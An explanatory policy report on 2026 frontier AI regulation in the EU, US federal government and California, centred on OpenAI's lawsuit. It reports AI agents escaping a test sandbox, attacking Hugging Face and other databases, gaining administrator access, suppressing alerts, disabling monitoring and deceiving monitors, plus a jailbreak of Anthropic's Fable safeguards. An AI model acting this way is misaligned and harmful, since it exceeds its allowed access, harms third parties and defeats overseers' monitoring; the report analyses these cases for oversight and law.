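Lawyers quoted in the coverage doubt that the Act applies to the summer's incidents. It exempts research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market, and the agents got out while the companies were testing them. The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026) reported that Virkkunen considers the existing rules adequate for rogue agents.

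The lawyers' argument is strongest for a model that the company has never released, and weaker for the OpenAI incident, which involved two models, one of them the company's existing flagship. Article 55 also refers to systemic risks from a model's "development", which would make little sense if the duty began only at release. The Code, which OpenAI and Anthropic both signed, also covers risks that arise before release. But the exemption is in the Act itself, and a voluntary code cannot override it. Until a court rules, a company can contest any fine for what happened in its laboratory.

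The duty to report incidents is uncertain too. The Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as death, serious damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face hack but that future incidents might not qualify. For example, a company might not have to report a model that broke out but was caught before it damaged anything, although regulators would probably learn as much from that case as from one with victims.

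OpenAI seems to interpret the duty narrowly. It reported the Hugging Face hack but, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (18 September), filed no formal report about its agents' activity on RubyGems, an online software library. Independent researchers had found that the agents targeted the site in May and looked for a way to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the site for harmless tasks and to collect public information, and that it could not confirm the attempted exploit.

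Accounts conflict over another case, in which OpenAI's agents used a German-language website as a message board. Cornelißen writes that the Commission confirmed receiving a report about it, while Euractiv writes that OpenAI did not report it. The Commission could end such confusion by publishing a list of the reports it receives, with sensitive details removed.

### Complaints and whistleblowers

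The AI Office has opened three channels for reporting suspected violations, but the public cannot use any of them to complain that a developer has breached its duties concerning AI models. The European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool*, which is open to everyone, covers AI systems such as chatbots and excludes breaches of Articles 53 to 55, which set out those duties.

Businesses that build products on another company's model can complain if they think that company has breached those articles. According to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models*, they must sign a form and identify themselves. The AI Office promises to treat the information confidentially, but a small business may still hesitate to accuse a developer it depends on.

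The whistleblower tool is likely to be more useful for severe risks. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) reports that the tool opened in November 2025 to employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies. They can report in any official EU language and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox, all without revealing who they are. The tool is open to a wider group than SB 53 protects.

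Since 2 August 2026, EU law has also prohibited retaliation against people who report breaches of the AI Act, as the Law Society of Ireland's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act* explained in advance. That may not help an engineer in San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters. SB 53's protection does not cover reports to a regulator in Brussels, so such an engineer would have to rely mainly on staying anonymous.

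### Does the AI Office have enough people and information?

The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the new powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Asked about capacity, Virkkunen replied that 40 of the Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Their work may include reading every framework and model report, following up incidents and testing models that a developer could replace within months.

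The shortage limits some of the AI Office's powers more than others. Requesting information takes little effort because the company does most of the work. A small team can also find a single flaw quickly, as the UK's AI Security Institute did when it got past GPT-5.3-Codex's safeguards in about ten hours. Showing that a company's whole safety case is wrong takes far more work, and the company's lawyers would contest every step.

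The Commission responds that the Office has outside help. It can call on a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford, and a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, though most of the panel's members have other jobs. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by 10 September, according to Cornelißen, but its access came slowly. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) described the delay, which arose while the EU still depended on Anthropic's goodwill. The Commission can now demand access, so it would be partly responsible for a similar delay in future.

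The AI Office alone enforces the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026), so slow national governments are a smaller problem here than elsewhere in the Act. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026) reported that by March 2026 only eight member states had told the Commission who their main contact for supervising AI was.

Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face hack from a company blog post, according to Gao. He urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

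The Commission disputes his account of how it found out. *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies* quotes an official who said on 31 July that both companies had informed the Commission of their incidents "bilaterally before they become public". Both versions could be true, since a private message to the Commission would not have reached members of Parliament. The official's statement doesn't specify how long before publication the companies made contact, and a few hours' warning would have given the AI Office little chance to act.

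Benifei's complaint fits the RubyGems case better. The agents targeted the site in May, and the public learned of it in September from independent researchers. The EU's rules do not require an independent investigation even when a company reports an incident, as GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* points out. Unless the AI Office investigates, it has to rely largely on the company's account of what went wrong.

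## What has the US federal government asked of the companies?

By June 2026 Congress had passed no law on frontier AI comparable to the EU's, so federal officials relied on executive orders, agreements with the companies, and powers designed for other purposes. President Biden made safety reports compulsory in 2023, and President Trump repealed the requirement in January 2025. The Trump administration then focused on stopping states from regulating AI. After Anthropic restricted its Mythos model in April 2026, the administration asked developers to let officials test new models before release. Participation was voluntary, but in June the government used export controls to force two Anthropic models off the market for nearly three weeks. The Pentagon also penalised Anthropic for refusing to drop two limits on military use of its models, and courts have disagreed about whether it could legally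 do so.

### Biden's reporting duties and their repeal

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, three months after the first companies made their White House commitments. The order, Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), relied on the Defense Production Act, a law from 1950 that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. It covered companies that were developing, or intended to develop, a model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower. These companies had to tell the government:

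- what they were training and how they protected the training process;
- who held the model's weights, and how they kept them secure;
- how the model had performed in red-teaming, and what they had done to make it safer.

These reports could have resolved questions that Wang and colleagues could not answer from public documents, particularly about the security of model weights. But the companies reported to the government, not the public. The order also set no standard that a model had to meet, so a company could report alarming test results and still release the model.

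Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, as Mondaq notes. The compulsory duties had lasted less than 15 months, but the order's computing threshold survived in state law. CSIS traces the thresholds in many state bills to Biden's order, and SB 53 uses the same figure of 10^26.

### The attempts to override state laws

The Trump administration wants preemption, meaning a federal law that overrides state laws on the same subject. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of a budget bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Three months later, Newsom signed SB 53.

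The administration then looked for ways to discourage state AI laws without going through Congress. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that federal agencies consider a state's AI rules when they award AI-related funding. In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order that created a litigation task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also outlined possible limits on federal funding for states with "onerous AI laws".

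A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order. Congress can override the law, or a court can strike it down if it conflicts with federal law or the Constitution, so the task force has to persuade judges. Without a federal statute on frontier AI, SB 53 has little federal law to conflict with, and the task force would probably have to rely on constitutional arguments, such as a claim that California is burdening interstate trade.

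In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress pass a light national framework to replace existing and future state AI laws. Congress had not passed one by June, when CSIS completed its analysis, although Pillsbury, a law firm, described a bipartisan draft that would temporarily override state laws.

By then the Justice Department had joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado. The Colorado law it challenges concerns algorithmic discrimination, such as unfair automated decisions about jobs or loans, and does not regulate catastrophic risk. A ruling against that law would not invalidate California's SB 53, though the court's reasoning might help someone challenge it.

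The pressure did not stop the largest states from regulating AI. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in the same month as Trump's order, and Illinois later approved a law requiring audits. California's SB 53 was still in force in autumn 2026, when OpenAI and Newsom sought to strengthen it. Smaller states, or those more dependent on federal grants, may have been more cautious.

### Five companies agree to government testing

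The administration had treated safety rules mainly as an obstacle, but frontier AI became a national security matter for it because Mythos could find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said the White House was considering an order under which future models with major security implications would be "released in the wild after they've been proven safe" (quoted by CSIS). Such an order would have been close to a licensing system.

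The government began with agreements. On 5 May, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached agreements on national security testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. CAISI, formerly the US AI Safety Institute, already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI from August 2024. MeriTalk reported that CAISI had renegotiated those two to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

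Under the agreements, a company gives CAISI a model before releasing it, often with the safeguards reduced or removed so that evaluators can measure what the model can do if someone gets past them. Experts from other agencies can take part, some tests can happen in classified settings, and CAISI can test the model again after release.

CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, some of them on unreleased models. These evaluations give the government much better evidence than any nonprofit can get from public documents. But NIST did not disclose how many led a company to change or delay a model. It described the agreements as supporting "voluntary product improvements" and mentioned no power to stop a release.

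Meta was not one of the five. According to Hale's *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (2026), the White House called on Meta in June to submit its models too.

### The voluntary scheme of June 2026

In May, Trump postponed signing an order on federal vetting of AI models because he worried it could weaken America's technological lead (PBS, *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting*, 2026). The rejected draft allowed the government up to 90 days with a model before other trusted partners received it. BGR (2026), a lobbying firm, says some industry officials had pushed for 14 days. The order Trump signed on 2 June allows up to 30 days (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026).

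Under the scheme, the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests to set a threshold for hacking ability, and a developer can ask whether a model it is building crosses that threshold. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure, for example, can use the model to find and repair their security flaws before attackers have anything similar.

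Trump's order asks for more than Biden's in one respect, because officials get the model itself and not just the company's report on it. In most other respects it asks for less:

| | Biden's order, 2023 | Trump's order, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Is it compulsory? | Yes | No |
| Which models does it cover? | Those above a published computing threshold | Those above a classified threshold for hacking ability |
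| Which dangers does it address? | Weapons of mass destruction, hacking, and evasion of human control | Hacking |
| What does the government receive? | Reports on training, security and test results | Access to the model for up to 30 days |
| Can the government use it to block a release? | No | No |

The June order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Companies can refuse to take part without breaking any rule, and those that do take part can still release a model that worries the government.

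Officials had 60 days to work out the framework's details. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that they met the 1 August deadline, but that the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that it was still unpublished on 10 September. A coalition of groups from the left and right called for its release. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) noted that the preview had largely left out open-source developers, so the big companies knew rules that many of their smaller competitors did not.

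The government has good reason to keep the tests themselves secret, because developers could train a model to score just below a published threshold, and detailed hacking tests might help attackers. Neither risk explains why it would hide the rest of the framework, such as how it chooses trusted partners or what it expects a company to do after a worrying result. Outsiders could score companies against the White House commitments of 2023 because those were public, but they cannot check whether a company is keeping to a secret framework.

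### The export directive on Fable and Mythos

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, a week after Trump signed the order. Both used the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work.

Three days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get an export licence before giving any foreign person access to either model. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes it as an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs an export licence for something it could previously do without one. US export law can treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the requirement also covered foreign customers living there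 and Anthropic's foreign employees.

The letter took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, although the letter did not formally ban them for Americans. The US had no frontier AI statute, but its government had in effect recalled a model used by the general public, seven weeks before the European Commission gained an explicit power to order a recall.

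#### How dangerous was the flaw?

The directive followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter warned that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models, according to a Reuters report cited in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'* (Kim, 2026). Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the more advanced model's full hacking abilities.

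Anthropic disputed this in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), writing that the technique had exposed only a few simple vulnerabilities. It later tested other models on the same problems. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same flaws. In one case Fable had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5.

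Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but it named the models, so others with access to the Amazon report could check the comparison. The outcome of the dispute also fits Anthropic's account better. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also refused harmless coding requests more often, and the government lifted the controls. If the workaround had given access to all of the model's hacking abilities, a filter for one technique would probably not have been enough. However, other concessions may have mattered more to the government than the filter.

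#### Does the directive still apply?

After the government gave its approval on 26 June, some US organisations regained access to Mythos. The Commerce Department then lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable the next day. According to Bove (2026), Lutnick confirmed the change and said officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests.

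In the post announcing the end of the controls, Anthropic promised to give the government expanded early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security. It also promised to notify officials quickly of serious jailbreaks, assign staff to joint research and provide computing power for government tests. Anthropic described these commitments as a mix of existing work and its own new proposals, and there is no stated penalty for breaking them. But Anthropic's best product had just been off the market for nearly three weeks, which gave the company a strong incentive to offer what officials wanted.

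According to DW, the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Once the government had shown that it could remove a model from the market overnight, a company had to consider what might happen if it declined even an informal request.

The directive is hard to reconcile with the spirit of the June order, which had disclaimed compulsory licensing ten days earlier. But the two can legally coexist, because the disclaimer limits only one section of the order and the Commerce Department used a different power. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the likely source of that power. The department regularly sends such letters to stop sales of chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, but it had never used one to cut off every foreigner from an AI model. Bloomberg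 Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) questioned whether export law lets the government control the mere use of a model. Lifting these controls did not settle that question or prevent the department from sending another letter.

Anthropic did not object to the government having the power to block dangerous releases, but it wanted a "statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It argued that recalling models over flaws this narrow would halt almost every new release in the industry. Just Security argued that an administration that will not support general safety rules may have only private, one-off orders to use when a model alarms it, and that companies cannot prepare for an unpublished standard.

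### The Pentagon asks Anthropic to drop two restrictions

In the Pentagon dispute, the government objected to limits Anthropic had placed on its product, Claude. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic let the Pentagon use it in many ways that it forbade to ordinary customers, including for offensive cyber operations, but its terms always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what followed in detail.

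For some time the Pentagon had accepted these terms. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run lethal weapons by itself, and that existing law did not account for what AI could do with data about Americans.

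In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the defence secretary), ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services. On 24 February he met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but said other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree.

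He said that if Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to provide Claude without the restrictions. Biden had used the same act to make companies report on safety.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military.

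The Pentagon had a serious argument that decisions about war belong to an elected government, and that a commander does not want to discover during an operation that a supplier's terms forbid something the law allows. This is a reason to switch suppliers, which Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon do. But it does not explain why a company that sells software to an army contractor's accounts department should have to cut off that customer too.

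### Why two courts disagreed

As Anthropic (2026) explained in a brief, the Pentagon made two designations under two different statutes. A federal district court in San Francisco heard the challenge to one, and the challenge to the other went straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

| Date in 2026 | San Francisco | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocks the government's measures | |
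| 8 April | | The court declines to suspend the designation while it considers the case |
| 27 August | Lin rules for Anthropic on most claims | |
| 25 September | | The court upholds the designation by two votes to one |
| 13 October | | Anthropic asks all the court's judges to rehear the case |

Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and had given the company no fair chance to respond beforehand. The government's entire justification was a four-page memorandum, most of which relied on the claim that Anthropic could access its models through a back door after delivering them. By August the government no longer relied on this claim, because Anthropic has no such access. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Lin noted that the Pentagon had threatened to declare Anthropic essential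 to national security days before declaring it a threat, and had kept negotiating with the company afterwards.

MeriTalk reported that the ruling permanently blocked the designation, and Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) expected the government to appeal.

The Washington court, by contrast, upheld the other designation, and Anthropic requested a rehearing, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. The ruling still stood in mid-November, so Anthropic remained designated under one statute although Lin had thrown out the designation under the other.

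The judges may have been considering different dangers. Lin's finding about the back door concerned models that Anthropic had already delivered. At the Washington hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas said that the Pentagon would soon need newer models and that "AI three months from now will be totally different" (quoted in Axios, *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*, 2026). Anthropic cannot alter a model after delivering it, but it decides how to train the next one. Judge Karen Henderson, at the same hearing, called the designation "a spectacular overreach".

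### Can a company keep a promise that a government customer dislikes?

Anthropic kept its two restrictions despite more pressure than any frontier developer had publicly faced over a promise. This suggests that companies don't always give way when a commitment becomes expensive. But the restrictions did not keep AI out of the uses Anthropic objected to, because the Pentagon could turn to suppliers that accepted its clause.

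Even a complete victory in court would not change this. Lin wrote that the Pentagon is free to choose its AI vendor, and her ruling does not require it to accept any company's terms. The First Amendment part of the ruling protects a company that criticises the government. A company that quietly refused the same clause would therefore have a weaker First Amendment claim, although it could still argue that the Pentagon had misused the statute or denied it a fair process.

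The restrictions were also weaker in practice than they may have sounded, because they existed only in the contract. Anthropic cannot see how the Pentagon uses Claude and has no technical means of stopping a prohibited use, so if the Pentagon had signed the terms and ignored them, the company might never have known.

The Washington ruling could affect safety promises more broadly. Every frontier developer can influence its next model. Safety frameworks depend on that ability, because a developer that finds a new danger is supposed to retrain the model or add safeguards. If the government is allowed to treat that ability as a security risk in a company it distrusts, other developers have a reason not to argue with officials about how the government uses AI.

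The Pentagon's "all lawful uses" wording still excludes anything Congress prohibits, so a law against fully autonomous weapons or AI-driven mass surveillance would bind every supplier.

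## What happened when regulators first tried to enforce?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, was already in force, but the state said the hack fell below the law's reporting threshold. In November the state sued OpenAI under older laws against unfair competition and public nuisance, alleging that the company had misled the public about how safely it tests its models. OpenAI answered that the suit singles it out for a problem every major developer has found. A group of nonprofits and the Federal Trade Commission have also turned to laws that aren't specific to AI. By early December no regulator had announced a penalty under a frontier AI law.

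### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was running the agents in a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to contain them. They escaped to the public internet and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. According to the California Attorney General's later complaint, the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents acting together. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the complaint, reports that about 1,200 agents took part in a message board and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, taking roughly 17,600 hostile actions. That is an average of almost five a minute, day and night, so a company would need automated monitoring to catch such an attack quickly.

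OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. It announced an "unprecedented cyber incident" on 21 July (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*) and published a technical report on the breach in August. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reported that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several signs, some weeks old, that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments. OpenAI also admitted that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers thought important, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).

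These admissions may hurt OpenAI more in court than the escape itself. Even a careful company can miss a flaw once if nobody knew about it, but OpenAI had already had warnings.

### Why SB 53 did not require a report

SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. Pho reported that the state said the Hugging Face hack did not meet the threshold. The table compares the facts of the hack with the four kinds of incident in the statute.

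| What developers must report | The July 2026 hack |
|---|---|
| Theft of, or tampering with, a model's weights that causes death or injury | No reported death or injury |
| Loss of control of a model that causes death or injury | OpenAI lost control, but with no reported death or injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion of property damage | No reported harm on this scale |
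| A model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, except in a test designed to provoke this | Arguable |

Only the deception category gave the state room to disagree. The complaint says OpenAI has trained and tested models that "conceal and attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior". If the agents did this in July, OpenAI could not easily have relied on the exception for tests, which covers only tests meant to bring out deception and not, for instance, a test of hacking skill.

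The state would still have to show that the agent deceived someone, and an agent can escape through a security flaw without doing so. The state would also have to show that the deception materially increased the risk of a disaster large enough to meet the act's definition, and a break-in at one company is weak evidence of that.

The requirement of death or injury also explains how OpenAI could have lost control of its agents dozens of times without having to report any of these incidents to the state.

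### Did OpenAI leave out risk ratings it had promised?

SB 53 also requires a large developer to follow its own compliance framework. Forlini reported that the Midas Project accused OpenAI in September of breaking this rule. OpenAI's framework requires it to place each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers, including harmful manipulation and loss of control.

OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. None of the three system cards mentioned the tiers, so twelve ratings were missing.

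OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied. It had assessed the models under its older, voluntary Preparedness Framework. It said the newer document explains how its existing practices "align with specific regulatory requirements".

This answer works better for some of the missing ratings than for others. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity under the voluntary framework, and that level closely matches the top tier for hacking in the compliance framework, so a reader can work out the missing tier. The voluntary framework also covers biological and chemical weapons. But it has no category for harmful manipulation or loss of control, so readers cannot work out those six ratings from the older assessments.

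OpenAI might also say that it assigned the tiers but kept them private. That would satisfy the framework if OpenAI promised only to rate the models, not to publish the ratings. An investigator could check the company's records to see whether it rated them. Even if OpenAI kept that promise, SB 53 separately requires it to publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments at each release, and the act covers loss of control. The missing rating for loss of control is hardest to excuse for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released after its agents had escaped and hacked another company.

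If each release counts as one violation, the maximum penalty is $3 million. If each missing rating does, it is $12 million.

### From investigation to lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in September. A coalition of 15 states also demanded an explanation from OpenAI, according to *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office.

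According to the complaint, OpenAI announced a pause in training its most capable models on 25 September. California Attorney General Bonta served the company with an investigative subpoena on 30 September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The pause ended the next day.

The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI responded with only "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and that it refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the office and will continue to. The documents it handed over should show which account is more accurate, but they are not public.

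Bonta sued on 16 November, 47 days after serving the subpoena. The lawsuit gives the state more ways to obtain evidence, including questioning OpenAI's staff under oath. The state will probably need them, because in the complaint it blames the hack on a culture that put growth ahead of safety, which a company's blog posts are unlikely to prove. Bonta repeated the charge in a newsletter quoted in The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), writing that OpenAI had "disregarded red flags". According to NPR, the state also accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety.

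The defendants are OpenAI's corporation and the nonprofit that controls it. When the two reorganised in October 2025, the California Department of Justice negotiated conditions that it said would ensure "safety will be prioritized". Bonta could have sued to enforce those conditions, but the complaint's caption cites only the Unfair Competition Law and a Civil Code section on public nuisance.

### Which assurances does California call misleading?

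The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices in every industry. Bonta's office, for example, used it against the carmakers Hyundai and Kia in its *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, Restitution, and Other Equitable Relief*. A statement can break the law if it is likely to deceive the public, even if the company did not mean it to.

California alleges that OpenAI reassured the public about its testing but was much less careful in practice. The allegations below come from the complaint, mostly its opening pages, and the state has yet to prove them.

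| What OpenAI is said to have told the public | What California says was true |
|---|---|
| It ran experimental tests under strict control and with constant oversight | It ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped, and learned of the hack from the victim |
| It tested models in sandboxes strong enough to hold them | The test environment was "flawed and exploitable" |
| It monitored its models robustly | It lacked the continuous monitoring its Preparedness Framework called for |
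| It used appropriate safeguards throughout development | It deliberately removed or left out safeguards during training and experiments |

The oversight claim looks strongest, because OpenAI has conceded much of what the state needs to prove. The monitoring claim also draws on OpenAI's own publications. According to Boone, the company reported in October that agents working inside it had been able to suppress alerts and turn off monitoring. That report would help the state less if OpenAI had fixed the problem as soon as it found it.

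The claim about missing safeguards is weaker. The US government's evaluators also test models with the safeguards removed. This is reasonable if the sandbox contains the model, so the claim largely depends on the claims about containment and oversight.

The outcome will depend heavily on OpenAI's exact words. A promise of constant oversight is specific enough for a court to test against the facts, but a statement that the company takes safety seriously probably isn't, and OpenAI could argue that no reasonable person would have taken it as a guarantee. OpenAI can also point to its public warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks, which the complaint says go back nearly a decade, though the state uses the same warnings to argue that the company understood the danger.

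The third row of the table also matters for other developers, because a promise can still have legal consequences after a company moves it out of its compliance framework. SB 53's duty to comply does not cover the Preparedness Framework, but California is using that framework as evidence of what OpenAI led people to expect.

### What do the 80 losses of control show?

According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents "over 80 times during testing". NPR noted that this is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly and more than outside researchers had found.

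Some of the incidents were serious. The California Attorney General lists attacks on databases of code that many applications use, and on foreign government databases that hold sensitive health information. In another case, swarms of agents broke into OpenAI's infrastructure and gained administrator-level access to critical systems. An agent with enough control of its developer's systems might be able to interfere with the tools meant to monitor it.

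The figure of 80 is harder to interpret by itself. "Loss of control" could describe anything from an agent visiting a website that was off limits to a days-long attack, so the 80 incidents were not necessarily all as serious as the Hugging Face hack. The number of tests matters too. Eighty escapes in a thousand tests would suggest that the sandbox barely worked, while 80 in ten million would suggest rare failures that still needed fixing. A list of each incident's date, cause and consequences would resolve most of this uncertainty, but the state says OpenAI has refused to provide that kind of detail.

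The state may not need the details for its deception claim, though. If OpenAI told the public that its sandboxes were secure after learning of several escapes, the statement could be misleading even if none of the escapes did much harm. When OpenAI discovered the incidents is therefore more important than how many there were.

### Can unsafe testing be a public nuisance?

In California a nuisance is, broadly, something that harms health or interferes with people's use of their property, and it is public if it affects a considerable number of people at once. Typical examples are a factory that pollutes a neighbourhood and an obstruction on a public road. The state has to show that the interference is substantial and unreasonable, and that the defendant caused it.

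California argues that OpenAI's testing endangers anyone who relies on a computer connected to the internet, and mentions possible attacks on power grids, hospitals and banks. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) says the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's "unsafe experiments".

The state used nuisance law successfully in *People v. ConAgra* (2017), where a California appeals court held three companies responsible for lead paint in older homes because they had promoted it for indoor use while knowing it was hazardous. The complaint against OpenAI uses the word "knowingly" to make a similar argument. Causation may be simpler in the OpenAI case, since the company's own agents carried out the attack, with no customer or criminal as an intermediary.

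The number of people affected is a bigger obstacle. Lead paint was already in a great many homes, whereas the known victims of OpenAI's agents are particular companies, websites and databases. The attacks on hospitals and power grids have not happened. Courts can stop a nuisance before the worst harm occurs, as with explosives stored next to houses, but the state will need evidence that another escape is likely and could spread widely. OpenAI will presumably reply that it has since strengthened its safeguards. Bonta argues that OpenAI's lack of openness leaves the remaining risk unknown.

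### What California wants, and how OpenAI answers

The state wants an injunction ordering OpenAI to change its practices, and abatement of the danger it created. It also seeks disgorgement of any profit OpenAI made from the practices, and civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants. None of the remedies described in the coverage would directly compensate Hugging Face, and the complaint's title does not mention damages, although some news reports call this a claim for damages.

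The penalties depend on how a court counts violations. If each of the 80 losses of control is one violation, the two defendants together would owe $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. If the court counts each person who received a misleading statement, a million recipients would bring the maximum to $2.5 billion for each defendant. Judges have some freedom in choosing what to count and the amount. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, based on a count of many individual communications.

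The injunction could matter more than the money. For example, a judge could require independent checks of the sandbox, or require OpenAI to notify the state promptly when an agent escapes. But the judge would have to specify exactly what OpenAI must do, and even the developers disagree about which precautions work.

OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the suit seemed to target OpenAI alone over a problem that all the major developers had found. He told Boone that since the hack OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for recognising when agents depart from their instructions.

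Evidence suggests that the problem is widespread. Anthropic and Meta have disclosed hacks by their own systems. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) also cites METR's testimony to Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them. This evidence could help OpenAI against the nuisance claim, which requires a court to decide whether its conduct was unreasonable. It is little help against the deception claim, because a company's false description of its own testing is just as misleading if its rivals have similar accidents.

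Pusateri's answer also leaves out the subpoena dispute. If OpenAI has withheld what the state says it has withheld, that alone could explain why Bonta sued OpenAI first.

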